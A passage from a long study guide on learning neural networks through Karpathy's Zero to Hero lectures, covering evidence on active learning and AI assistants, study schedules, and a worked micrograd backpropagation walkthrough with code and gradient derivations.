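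### Whether typing along counts as doing

These studies are not clear evidence for Karpathy's code-alongs over 3Blue1Brown's explainers, because students in the Harvard lectures did more than watch. They had the same worked problems in front of them as the active groups and filled in the answers along with the instructor, but they did not attempt the problems themselves before seeing the solutions.

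Someone who copies each line of micrograd as Karpathy types it is in much the same position. They end up with a working program, but Karpathy has made every decision in it. Unlike the physics students, they can stop the video whenever they like. A 3Blue1Brown viewer who pauses before the calculus chapter reaches its answer and works out the derivative on paper is learning more actively, in the sense that mattered at Harvard, than someone who types along for two hours without stopping.

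Code has one clear advantage over a video, because it gives the learner feedback. Koedinger and colleagues thought that quick feedback and hints might be what made their exercises effective, and they contrasted those exercises with activities in other courses that lacked both. A program's feedback is fast but limited. If a learner mistypes a minus sign, their gradient differs from the one on Karpathy's screen and they have to find out why. But if they copy everything perfectly, they get the right numbers whether or not they understand them, so matching numbers show only that they typed the code correctly.

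The fifth lecture is closer to the active classes because learners work out the gradients by hand. They can check each answer against PyTorch's before watching Karpathy's solution, so they find out immediately if they are wrong, though not why. For backpropagation, this lecture probably improves a learner's ability to compute and debug more than carefully rewatching the first one would.

Copying can still be useful for a complete beginner. Someone who has never seen an autograd engine is unlikely to invent one, and research on worked examples suggests that novices can gain from studying a finished solution before trying a problem themselves. Copying does harm when the learner keeps doing it after the idea has become familiar.

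A sensible way to combine the two is to watch 3Blue1Brown's backpropagation chapters, then work out the gradients for a neuron like the one above, using different numbers and without looking back at the videos. This shows learners within an hour whether they have the same problem as Cho's video viewers. If they don't, they are ready for micrograd, where the equivalent check is to delete the code that computes gradients and rewrite it without the video. People who only need to follow a discussion can stop after the first check.

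An experiment could settle how much coding adds to learning neural networks by giving beginners who know Python the same number of hours, perhaps ten, with either 3Blue1Brown's videos and some paper exercises or Karpathy's first lecture and time to rework the code. Weeks later, it would test both groups on all five tasks in the first table, including finding a planted bug in a network. Cho's study is the closest of those above, but it lasted an hour and tested only whether people could recognise the right explanation. The group that wrote code would very likely do better at implementing and debugging, since only they would have practised either. The result for explaining and predicting is much harder to guess, and those are the only tasks that matter for people heading to a reading group.

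## How to code along and still learn

Since Karpathy makes all the decisions in a code-along, a learner who wants to practise making them has to put the video away at short intervals and write the same code without it. For each lecture, the steps are:

1. Watch ten to twenty minutes without typing, and stop when Karpathy finishes a piece of the program.
2. Close the video and write that piece from memory.
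3. Run it, and test it against numbers that are easy to predict.
4. Compare it with Karpathy's version and write down every difference.
5. After the last segment, do the exercises that Karpathy lists under the video.

In lecture two, for example, Karpathy builds his letter-pair table by counting how often each letter follows each other letter, then divides each row by its total to get probabilities. In PyTorch, one short line does this, using an option that keeps the 27 row totals in a column. Without the option, the line still runs, but it divides the counts by the wrong totals. Someone typing along copies the option and never sees the problem, but someone writing from memory will often forget it. If they predict that every row should add up to one and check, they will find that the rows don't, which gives them a reason to learn what the option does when they go back to Karpathy's version.

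Learners need to test their code before comparing it with Karpathy's, because once they have seen the right answer they can no longer find the mistake on their own. After about fifteen minutes without progress, though, it makes sense to rewatch the segment, close the video and start over.

### Watching the lecture twice

Calvin University suggests a different order on a course page that lists the micrograd lecture as optional material. Students watch the whole video and take notes on the concepts, do a set of exercises, then watch the video again and code along with Karpathy. They know what they are building before they start typing, which helps with micrograd's slow first hour.

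The disadvantages of Calvin's order are that two viewings take 4 hours and 50 minutes before any pauses, and that students write the code with the answer on screen in the last step. The exercises in the middle partly make up for this. A complete beginner could follow this order for lecture one, then rewrite the code with the video closed, and switch to short segments from lecture two onward.

### How to tell that copying has failed

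A learner can copy a program correctly without understanding it, so they have to do something new with it to test their understanding. The simplest check is to rewrite it from an empty file a few days later. People who only copied it often remember what it does but not what to write first.

Changing the design is a harder check. Suppose a network reads three letters and represents each with two numbers, so its first layer takes six inputs. A learner who wants it to read four letters must also widen that layer to eight inputs. If they forget, PyTorch stops with an error message that it cannot multiply a 32 × 8 array by a 6 × 100 one. A learner who understands the layer will see that the 6 must become an 8, while one who copied the code without thinking about the arrays will probably undo the change or paste the message into a chatbot.

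### Worked examples and blank functions

Copying is still a reasonable way to begin. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who studied worked examples, which are problems with complete solutions, with students who spent their time solving problems. Those who studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. Sweller's explanation is that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a novice who is searching for a solution has little capacity left to learn.

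The advantage shrinks as learners gain experience, and it can reverse. Slava Kalyuga, who worked with Sweller, called this the expertise reversal effect. Experienced learners already know the steps, so they spend time checking a full explanation against what they know when they could be practising. This happens within a few lectures of Zero to Hero. The training loop barely changes from one language model to the next, so by lecture four a learner should be able to pause the video and write it before Karpathy does.

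In a completion problem, the teacher supplies part of a solution and the learner writes the rest. Jeroen van Merriënboer tried this in an introductory programming course for secondary school students around 1990. Students who completed and modified unfinished programs were later better at writing new ones than students who had written whole programs from the start.

The GPT-2 notebook that Nanda and Smith recommend is a long completion problem. It gives the learner an outline of the model with the contents of each function left blank. Tests for each piece pass an array into the learner's function and check that the result has the right shape or values, so a learner who gets one component wrong finds out before building others on top of it.

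Their rule against copying and pasting matters because the tests check only the code, so a pasted answer passes as easily as one that took an hour. Nanda and Smith also think the best way to learn coding skills is to struggle to make something work, including dealing with unexpected practical problems, and pasting removes that struggle. Typing out someone else's answer follows the wording of the rule but probably teaches no more than pasting it, and an experiment with coding assistants gives some evidence for this.

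### Experiments on AI help

A coding assistant can now fill in every blank in such a notebook in a minute or two. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this kind of help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

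The assistant group did much worse on the quiz, averaging 50% against 67% according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 17%, but its reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, larger than the one in the Harvard physics experiment. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the result may also apply to experienced engineers who are new to neural networks.

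Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups.

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
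| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the second program | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

In this experiment, the people in the bottom row, who asked an assistant to find their mistakes, were the slowest and learned the least. That is the most worrying result for someone coding along, because when a gradient doesn't match the one on Karpathy's screen, asking an assistant to find the mistake feels more like learning than asking it to write the program.

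The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger programmers. Anthropic draws no causal conclusion from the patterns. Even the better groups mostly scored about the same as people without an assistant. The table suggests that some uses do little harm, but it is poor evidence that any of them help.

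Errors may explain part of the difference. The typical participant without an assistant ran into three errors, while the typical assistant user ran into one. Participants without an assistant also ran into more errors specific to Trio. The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors, which is plausible, although they did not test it separately.

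They also compared nine people who pasted the assistant's code with nine who typed it out by hand. Those who typed took longer, and their quiz scores were not noticeably different. This is the closest evidence available on typing along with a video, and it is discouraging. Karpathy explains his code as he goes, which should help, but a learner could get that benefit without typing.

The study's main limitation is its length. Participants spent about an hour on it, were told to work as fast as possible and had no particular reason to care about Trio. A motivated learner with no deadline would probably delegate less. But Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with tools that complete code automatically or work on their own, since users of those tools don't even have to write a question.

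*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. At a school in Turkey in autumn 2023, teachers reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam with no help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version called GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor was given the correct solution and common mistakes, along with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

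| Practice condition | Practice score | Change in exam score, relative to books only |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | – |
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes lowered practice scores far more than exam scores, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students using it as a crutch. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?" Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that would not solve the main problem.

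The students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. The programmers in the Trio experiment judged their learning more accurately, since the group without AI reported learning more. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) considered learning through AI shallower than learning by reading and trial and error, and one said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced". Interviews can't show whether that is true, but a learner who suspects the same can test it by rewriting something without help.

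AI help can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to solve mathematics problems with no hints, hints written by human tutors, or hints written by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints, and its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-tutor group. The learners who got ChatGPT's hints still had to work on the problems themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly interprets the trials as suggesting that the effect on learning depends on how people and AI divide the thinking, not on the technology itself.

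### Using an assistant while coding along

Nanda tells learners not to copy and paste, but in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. He thinks people use them too passively, for example by asking for a summary of a paper, which makes it hard to tell whether they have understood it. He recommends asking the model for exercises and questions, answering them, and having it point out what was wrong or missing. He also explains the whole paper to the model in his own words and asks for criticism.

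Models tend to criticize a user's own work too gently, so he hides whose work it is. He might tell the model that a friend wrote the text and wants brutally honest feedback, so that the model has to criticize the text to please him. The same methods work for code. After the micrograd lecture, a learner could explain why gradients add up when one value feeds two calculations, and ask the model to find the weakest point in the explanation. A model can also plant a bug in a working program for the learner to find, which gives practice in debugging, the skill that suffered most in the Trio experiment.

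Learners are safest switching off automatic completion while they write code and asking an AI assistant only about concepts, such as what a PyTorch function does. If they get stuck on a bug, they can ask which quantity to check next instead of asking for the fix. They can also imitate GPT Tutor by giving the assistant Karpathy's finished code and telling it to give hints but never show that code. Students who used GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than students with books, so learners should expect this to help them get stuck less often, at most. Karpathy accepts Copilot's suggestions in lecture seven, but he could write every line without it.

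### Ten hours a week

Pausing, rebuilding and fixing mistakes take much longer than watching Karpathy's 14 hours and 32 minutes of video. A reasonable starting assumption is three hours of work for each hour of video, including the viewing, or about 44 hours in total. At ten hours a week, a six-week plan would leave about 16 hours for other work.

| Week | Lectures | Time on lectures | What to do with the rest |
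|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (backpropagation) | 7 h 15 min | Watch 3Blue1Brown's backpropagation chapters first and work out some gradients on paper |
| 2 | 2 and 3 (letter pairs, multilayer perceptron) | 9 h 36 min | List whatever would not come back from memory |
| 3 | 4 (activations and gradients) | 5 h 45 min | Rebuild week two's network from an empty file |
| 4 | 5 and 6 (manual backpropagation, WaveNet) | 8 h 33 min | Finish the exercises |
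| 5 | 7 (GPT) | 5 h 48 min | Rebuild the GPT with the video closed |
| 6 | 8 (tokenizer) | 6 h 39 min | Change something in the GPT and predict the effect before running it |

The number of hours a learner spends on each hour of video matters more than anything else in this plan. Some learners, especially those new to PyTorch, will need five, which makes it a nine-week plan. Someone who spends twelve hours on the micrograd lecture in week one should extend the timetable straight away, because if they fall behind, they will skip the rebuilding first and go back to copying. A learner with a fixed deadline can drop lecture eight, since no other lecture depends on it.

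Finishing is harder than the table makes it look. In the Georgia Tech psychology course discussed earlier, only about 4% of the people who registered took the final exam. Zero to Hero has no registration or exam, so nobody can calculate the same figure for it.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) gives some idea of the odds of finishing similar material alone. It taught much of ARENA's curriculum part-time in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks, wrote code in pairs and studied about three and a half more hours during the week on average. Of the 21 who started, 19 finished. These 19 put their chances of completing ARENA's curriculum on their own at 41.8% on average, and nine of them said 30% or less.

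Those figures are guesses about something the participants never tried, and people who sign up for a weekly class may be the ones who least trust themselves to study alone. But TARA had chosen these participants from 46 applicants, and they had just got through most of the material, so 41.8% is probably too high for a typical person starting the same work at home.

A learner can do some of what TARA did without joining a programme. Two people who meet at a fixed time each week can rebuild the same segment separately and then explain their code to each other, which quickly exposes any line that one of them copied without understanding. TARA also took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and returned 165 to those who finished.

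## Building an automatic differentiation engine with micrograd

The first program to rebuild this way is micrograd, the autograd engine from Karpathy's opening lecture, *The spelled-out intro to neural networks and backpropagation*. It can differentiate any calculation whose basic operations have known derivatives, including a neural network's loss.

A program could get gradients by deriving a formula for each one, as a calculus student would, but Karpathy points out that for a real network the formula would have thousands of terms. Nudging each parameter in turn is too slow, as the first section explained. Micrograd instead uses reverse-mode automatic differentiation. It records each operation as it happens, then goes through the record once from the result back to the inputs, multiplying actual numbers as it goes. A single pass gives the derivative of one result with respect to every input,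 which suits a network with one loss and a great many parameters. (Forward-mode differentiation works from the inputs to the result and needs a pass for each input, so it suits calculations with few inputs and many results.)

### The Value object

Micrograd wraps each number in an object called a Value. Besides the number, a Value stores its gradient, which starts at zero, its parents, which are the Values that went into computing it, and a local backward rule, a small function that adds the right amounts to the parents' gradients. Karpathy's code calls the parents "children", which confuses some people at first. A minimal version with three operations looks like this:

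```python
import math

class Value:
    def __init__(self, data, parents=()):
        self.data = data
        self.grad = 0.0
        self.parents = parents
        self.pass_back = lambda: None

    def __add__(self, other):
        result = Value(self.data + other.data, (self, other))
        def rule():
            self.grad += result.grad
            other.grad += result.grad
        result.pass_back = rule
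        return result

    def __mul__(self, other):
        result = Value(self.data * other.data, (self, other))
        def rule():
            self.grad += other.data * result.grad
            other.grad += self.data * result.grad
        result.pass_back = rule
        return result

    def tanh(self):
        t = math.tanh(self.data)
        result = Value(t, (self,))
        def rule():
            self.grad += (1 - t**2) * result.grad
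        result.pass_back = rule
        return result
```

When Python evaluates `a + b` for two Values, it calls `__add__`, which computes the sum and stores a rule for passing gradients back to the parents, `a` and `b`. For each parent, the rule multiplies the gradient of the result by a local derivative, the rate at which the result changes with that parent. For addition, both local derivatives are 1, so the rule copies the gradient to both parents. For multiplication, each factor's local derivative is the other factor. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and its local derivative is 1 − t², where t is its output.

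This version fails on `a + 1` because the integer 1 has no `data`. Karpathy fixes that by wrapping plain numbers in a Value. `2 * a` needs a separate method, `__rmul__`, because Python first tries the integer's own multiplication method, which can't handle a Value. The remaining arithmetic needs only one new derivative, for raising a Value to a constant power, because a − b is a + (−1 × b) and a / b is a × b⁻¹.

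### One graph worked in full

Karpathy's main example starts from a = 2, b = −3, c = 10 and f = −2. The program computes e = a × b = −6, then d = e + c = 4, and then L = d × f = −8. The backward pass starts at L and sets its gradient to 1, the derivative of L with respect to itself.

| Value | Number | Gradient | How the program gets the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −8 | 1 | Starting value |
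| d | 4 | −2 | Other factor in d × f, times 1 |
| f | −2 | 4 | Other factor in d × f, times 1 |
| c | 10 | −2 | Copy of d's gradient, because d = e + c |
| e | −6 | −2 | Copy of d's gradient |
| a | 2 | 6 | b times e's gradient: −3 × −2 |
| b | −3 | −4 | a times e's gradient: 2 × −2 |

Karpathy considers finding the derivative of L with respect to c the step to understand, because c is the first value, working back from L, that affects L only through another value, d. L changes −2 times as fast as d, and d changes as fast as c, so the chain rule gives −2 × 1 = −2. The chain rule applies in the same way to every earlier value in a longer calculation.

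The learner can check the gradient of a without trusting this code. If a rises by 0.001 to 2.001, e becomes −6.003, d becomes 3.997 and L becomes −7.994. L rose by 0.006, and 0.006 / 0.001 = 6, which matches the gradient in the table. This test is called gradient checking, and a learner should run it on every new operation.

Gradients also show how to change all the inputs together to raise L. If each of the four inputs moves by 0.01 times its gradient, L should rise by about 0.01 × (6² + 4² + 2² + 4²) = 0.72. The new inputs are 2.06, −3.04, 9.98 and −1.96, and L becomes about −7.29, a rise of 0.71. Training uses the same step with the sign reversed to lower the loss.

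A nudge gives exactly 6 here, apart from rounding, because L is a straight-line function of a when the other inputs stay fixed. On a curve, the answer is slightly off. Karpathy's parabola, 3x² − 4x + 5, has a slope of 14 at x = 3, but a nudge of 0.001 gives 14.003. Nudging in both directions and dividing the difference by 0.002 removes nearly all of this error. Making the nudge much smaller doesn't work well because computers store only about 16 digits. For example, adding 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 leaves it at 2, so the estimated slope is zero.

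### Values that the calculation uses twice

The overwriting bug described earlier doesn't show up in the worked graph, because the graph uses each value only once. If the rules used `=` instead of the `+=` in the code above, all the gradients in the table would still be correct, but b = a + a would fail. Both parents of b are the same object, so the faulty rule would set the gradient of a to 1 twice, leaving it at 1 instead of 2.

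In a larger graph, an engine that overwrites gradients instead of adding them keeps only the contribution from the backward rule that runs last. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, (a × b) × (a + b) is 30, and its gradient with respect to a is 21, of which 15 comes through a × b and 6 through a + b. The faulty engine will report either 15 or 6. Increasing a by 0.001 and dividing the change in the result by 0.001 gives 21.003, so this check would show that either answer is wrong. The first test of a new engine should therefore include a value that is used in two places.

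### Running the rules in the right order

The program must not run a Value's rule until that Value has its whole gradient, which means running the rules of everything computed from it first. A topological order guarantees this. It is a list in which each Value comes after its parents, and the engine goes through it backwards:

```python
    def backward(self):
        order, seen = [], set()

        def visit(node):
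            if node not in seen:
                seen.add(node)
                for parent in node.parents:
                    visit(parent)
                order.append(node)

        visit(self)
        self.grad = 1.0
        for node in reversed(order):
            node.pass_back()
```

The `visit` function adds a Value to the list only after visiting all of its parents. Without `reversed`, the program would run the rule for e first, while e's gradient was still zero. In the end, d and f would have the correct gradients of −2 and 4, but a, b, c and e would have zero. Correct gradients near the output and zeros further back are the usual sign of this mistake.

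Some wrong orders are harder to spot. Take x = 3, u = 2x = 6, v = u + 1 = 7 and M = u × v = 42. The gradient of u is 13, with 7 coming directly from M and 6 through v. If the program runs u's rule before v's, it passes only the 7 back to x, so x gets a gradient of 14 instead of 26. The 6 is added to u afterwards, so u still ends up with the correct 13, and a test that checks only u will pass. The residual connections in a GPT reuse values in the same way.

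### A neuron, a layer and a training loop

Karpathy's neuron works like the single neuron described earlier, except that it has two inputs and passes the sum through tanh. The inputs are 2 and 0, the weights are −3 and 1, and the bias is about 6.88, a value he chose so that the gradients would be round numbers. The sum is 0.88 and the output is 0.707. The slope of tanh at that sum is 0.5, so the first weight's gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The second weight's gradient is 0 because its input is 0. PyTorch gives the same numbers.

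Karpathy then replaces tanh with its formula in terms of exponentials. The graph gets much longer, but the gradients of the inputs and weights stay the same. A programmer can treat a whole formula as one operation or break it into many, as long as each operation has the right local derivative.

A layer is a list of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and a multilayer perceptron feeds each layer's outputs to the next. Karpathy's network takes three inputs and has layers of four, four and one neurons. Including biases, it has 4 × 4 + 4 × 5 + 5 = 41 parameters. He trains it on four examples whose targets are 1 or −1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. With helper functions for the loss and the list of parameters, the training loop is:

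```python
for step in range(20):
    loss = squared_error(network, examples)
    for p in network.parameters():
        p.grad = 0.0
    loss.backward()
    for p in network.parameters():
        p.data -= 0.05 * p.grad
```

Karpathy at first left out the lines that reset the gradients, a mistake he says he has made 20 times. Each backward pass adds to the existing gradients, so a parameter whose true gradient stayed at 4 would be updated as though it were 4, then 8, then 12. His loss still fell, and at one point, after a brief jump, it reached about 0.000000007. The growing gradients had acted like a very large learning rate, but the problem was easy enough that the network trained anyway. When he fixed the bug, the loss fell more slowly. He expects that on a harder problem the network would have trained badly.

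A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct. A nudge test on the first step would not find this bug either, because the gradients start at zero, so the learner has to repeat the test on the second step.

The training loop only needs to reset the parameters' gradients, because each forward pass creates new Values for everything else. In a notebook, running `L.backward()` twice on the worked graph changes a's gradient from 6 to 24. The gradient more than doubles because the intermediate gradients accumulate too.

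Undecidable's *More Autograd* follows the same design with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Karpathy's repository also had ReLU and no tanh when he recorded the lecture. In *More Autograd*, a network with 337 parameters learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, with accuracy rising from 50% to 97.7% in 32 steps. The final accuracy is 125 of the 128 points the network trained on, so it doesn't show how well the network would do on new ones.

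The same post contains a good exercise in gradient checking. It gives the expected result for a single-neuron ReLU layer as an output of 0 and gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1. These gradients are right for a neuron with inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a positive sum. But an output of 0 almost certainly means that the sum was negative, so a small nudge to any weight would leave the output at 0 and every gradient should be 0. The post's code handles this case correctly, so the output and the gradients probably come from different runs.

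Undecidable had already built a neural network from scratch in a Carnegie Mellon course but still found networks mysterious until working through micrograd. Undecidable attributes this to the course's use of matrix operations and separate derivatives for each layer. This is one person's account, and the earlier course may have made micrograd easier.

### What single numbers leave out

Karpathy claims that micrograd is all anyone needs to train a network and that "everything else is just efficiency". He is right about the mathematics, but efficiency matters a great deal. Micrograd creates a Python object for every addition and multiplication, so even a small language model would be very slow. Summing a thousand or so terms can also produce a chain so long that `visit` reaches Python's limit on nested calls.

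The engine also gives no practice with arrays. There are no shapes to match, no matrices to transpose and no rows that PyTorch copies automatically. Someone can write a correct micrograd without ever making the tensor mistakes that Nanda and Smith warn about.

### Gradients of a linear layer

The fifth lecture, *Building makemore Part 4* (2022), covers this gap by working out gradients for whole tensors by hand. Karpathy's description tells viewers to attempt each step and play the video only when stuck.

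The central operation is the linear layer, Y = XW + b. In the last layer of Karpathy's network, X is 32 × 64, with one row for each example, W is 64 × 27, and b has 27 numbers. Y is therefore 32 × 27, and each row has a score for each of the 27 tokens. The gradient of the loss with respect to Y is the incoming gradient, G. It has the same shape as Y, because the gradient of the loss with respect to any array has the same shape as that array.

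Written out for a single entry, the layer is only multiplication and addition:

Y[i, j] = Σₖ X[i, k] × W[k, j] + b[j]

In principle, the chain rule for one weight adds up a term for every entry of Y, here 864 of them. mlfz's *Vectorizing backpropagation (in practice)* makes the general point that most of these terms are zero. The weight W[k, j] affects only column j of Y, through the 32 entries Y[i, j], and each of those changes X[i, k] times as fast as the weight. Adding up these contributions, and doing the same for the inputs and biases, gives:

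- gradient of W[k, j] = Σᵢ X[i, k] × G[i, j]
- gradient of X[i, k] = Σⱼ G[i, j] × W[k, j]
- gradient of b[j] = Σᵢ G[i, j]

The first sum, the gradient of W, is the matrix product XᵀG, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The second, the gradient of X, is GWᵀ. The gradient of b is the sum of G down its columns.

A small case is easy to check by hand. Let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let the weights be 2 and −1, and let G be 0.5 for the first example and −1 for the second. The first weight's gradient is 1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2.5, and the second's is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × (−1) = −3. The bias gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The gradient of X has rows (1, −0.5) and (−2, 1).

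In *Building makemore Part 4*, Karpathy says he can never remember the matrix formulas, so he reconstructs them from the shapes. The gradient of W must be 64 × 27. X is 32 × 64 and G is 32 × 27, so the only product that fits is XᵀG. This works for every layer in the lecture, but it fails when the weight matrix is square, because GᵀX, the transpose of the correct answer, then has the same shape. Many transformer layers have as many outputs as inputs, so it's worth also knowing how to derive the formula from a single entry.

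### Why copying forward means summing backward

The bias b has 27 numbers, and PyTorch adds it to a matrix with 32 rows by broadcasting, which treats b as if every row had its own copy. Raising one bias by 0.001 therefore raises 32 scores by 0.001 each, and the effect on the loss is the sum of 32 separate effects. So the gradient of b is a sum over rows, just as the gradient of a in a + a is a sum over its two uses.

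Conversely, if the forward pass adds up a row, each number in it affects the total at a rate of 1, so the backward pass copies the total's gradient to every number in the row. Karpathy uses this pairing, in which a broadcast in one pass becomes a sum along the same dimension in the other, to plan his code.

Forgetting the sum gives a 32 × 27 gradient for a bias of length 27. If the update is `b = b - 0.1 * grad`, PyTorch broadcasts again and `b` silently becomes a 32 × 27 matrix. The network keeps running until the batch size changes. The in-place update `b -= 0.1 * grad` raises an error immediately.

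The rule also applies to the table that turns each letter into a list of ten numbers. The forward pass often picks the same row of the table several times in a batch, so the backward pass has to add every gradient for a letter into that letter's row. Karpathy does this with a plain loop over the 32 × 3 letters in the batch.

### The gradient of the loss

The loss at the end of the network is cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p) over the examples, as in the first section. The raw scores, called logits, become probabilities through the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. For one example with scores z, the loss is

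−ln(probability of the correct token) = −z[correct] + ln(Σⱼ e^z[j])

The first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to the correct token's score and 0 with respect to the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to score i is e^z[i] divided by the total, which is the probability p[i]. So the gradient at each score is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Averaging the loss over n examples divides each gradient by n, giving (p − y)/n.

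Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct. The gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. A training step raises the first score and lowers the others, with the largest decrease for the wrong token with the highest probability. The gradients in each row add up to zero because the probabilities and y each add up to one. If the network gave the correct token a probability of 1, every gradient in the row would be zero and the example would not change the network.

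Before deriving this formula, Karpathy splits the loss calculation into eight small steps and works back through each one. One step subtracts the largest score in each row from every score in that row to keep the exponentials from getting too big. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss's gradient with respect to that amount should be zero, and Karpathy gets values around a billionth. The short formula gives the same answer as the eight steps and matches PyTorch to within about 5 billionths. Real programs use it because it is much faster.

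Batch normalization is the hardest exercise. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean over the 32 examples and divides by a measure of their spread, then rescales and shifts the result. Each input therefore affects the output directly, through the mean, and through the spread, and the backward pass has to add all three contributions. The mean also affects the spread, but that path contributes nothing because the differences from a mean add up to zero. Karpathy finishes with a single line of code that handles 64 neurons at once, and he says that getting from the formula on paper to this line is far from trivial.

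### Checking by hand and against PyTorch

The lecture compares every hand-written gradient with PyTorch's. A small function reports whether the two tensors match exactly, whether they match approximately, and the largest difference between them. This is faster than nudging parameters one at a time, which would need a separate run for each of thousands of parameters. But it requires a trusted engine, so nudging is still the better test for an operation PyTorch doesn't have.

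A mismatch may only mean that the learner hasn't finished. When a tensor feeds two later steps, its gradient stays wrong until both contributions have been added. Karpathy runs into this twice while working back through batch normalization. The first time, he predicts that the check will fail, but the second time the failure surprises him until he remembers that a contribution is still missing.

An incorrect gradient formula can still match the correct gradient when some values are zero. Karpathy therefore replaces biases that would normally start at zero with small random numbers. The gradient with respect to X, for example, is GWᵀ. If W is all zeros, then GWᵀ is zero, but so are 2GWᵀ and −GWᵀ, so either wrong formula would pass the check.

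The final hand-written backward pass is about 20 lines long, and a network trained with it reaches essentially the same loss as before. *Makemore4 Becoming a Backprop Ninja*, one learner's notes on the lecture, calls the tasks somewhat repetitive but says they give a good sense of what PyTorch does in the background.

These 20 lines work for one network only. A learner who adds a layer also has to write its backward pass, which micrograd does automatically. The obvious next project is to combine the two approaches by having each Value hold an array instead of a single number. *micrograd-tensor* does this with NumPy in about 240 lines, including a small network library. It still lacks features that make PyTorch fast, such as running on graphics processors and reusing memory.

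### Whether anyone needs to know this

Hardly anyone trains networks with hand-written gradients any more, and Karpathy agrees that nobody should. He recalls that writing them by hand was standard around 2012, and a program he wrote for a 2014 paper still had its own backward pass. Researchers then checked their gradients by nudging values slightly and measuring how the output changed. Today one line of PyTorch computes the gradients, so a learner could reasonably skip everything in this section.

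Karpathy's answer is that backpropagation is a "leaky abstraction". An abstraction lets people use something without knowing how it works, and it leaks when they have to know anyway. He first made the argument in a post (dated to December 2016 by *makemore_Backprop*, a learner's notebook for the lecture) and repeats it in the lecture. PyTorch will compute gradients for any network, but it won't warn the user when they are useless. For example, they may be close to zero because a neuron is on the flat part of its tanh curve, or grow or shrink out of control in a network that processes long sequences.

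Karpathy's best example is a bug he found in someone else's code. The programmer capped the loss to stop unusual examples from having too much influence. Suppose a prediction is off by 10, so the squared error is 100, and the cap is 1. Changing the prediction slightly leaves the capped loss at 1, so its gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the example it gets most wrong. The programmer should have capped the gradient. The code still runs, and the loss looks reasonable.

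The LessWrong post *neural networks as non leaky mathematical abstraction* takes the opposite view, that people can combine networks as building blocks without understanding their insides. It contrasts networks with the summation sign, which nobody can use without understanding numbers, operations and ranges. In a Hacker News thread, fjdjshsh also disputes the "leaky" label, because gradient sizes are a vital signal for debugging. But gradient sizes only help people who can interpret them, so that objection mostly supports Karpathy's advice.

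The two sides are partly talking about different people. Someone who applies a trained network, or trains a standard one with standard settings, can do a lot without thinking about gradients, but someone who writes a new loss or changes the architecture can make the capping mistake right away. Karpathy's examples show that people in the second group need to know how gradients behave. They are weaker evidence that anyone needs to write a backward pass for batch normalization. A learner who has finished micrograd already knows that a constant has a gradient of zero, which is enough to see why capping the loss is a mistake.

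Karpathy claims that the tensor exercises make people better at debugging, but he bases this on his own experience and offers no comparison with people who skipped them. The linear layer, the broadcasting rule and the cross-entropy gradient take an afternoon or so and apply to almost every language model. The batch normalization derivation takes much longer and is less useful to someone who plans to work with transformers, which normally use layer normalization instead. Learners who are short of time can skip it.

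## Training small character models and diagnosing them

A network with correct gradients can still train badly if its starting weights or learning rate are wrong. Lectures two to four of Zero to Hero address this problem using makemore and its file of 32,033 names. They begin with a model whose best parameters the learner can find by counting, then move to a network whose faults barely show in its results.

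### Letter pairs, counted and learned

In lecture two, the learner builds the 27 × 27 table of letter pairs twice, first by counting pairs and dividing each row by its total, then as a one-layer network.

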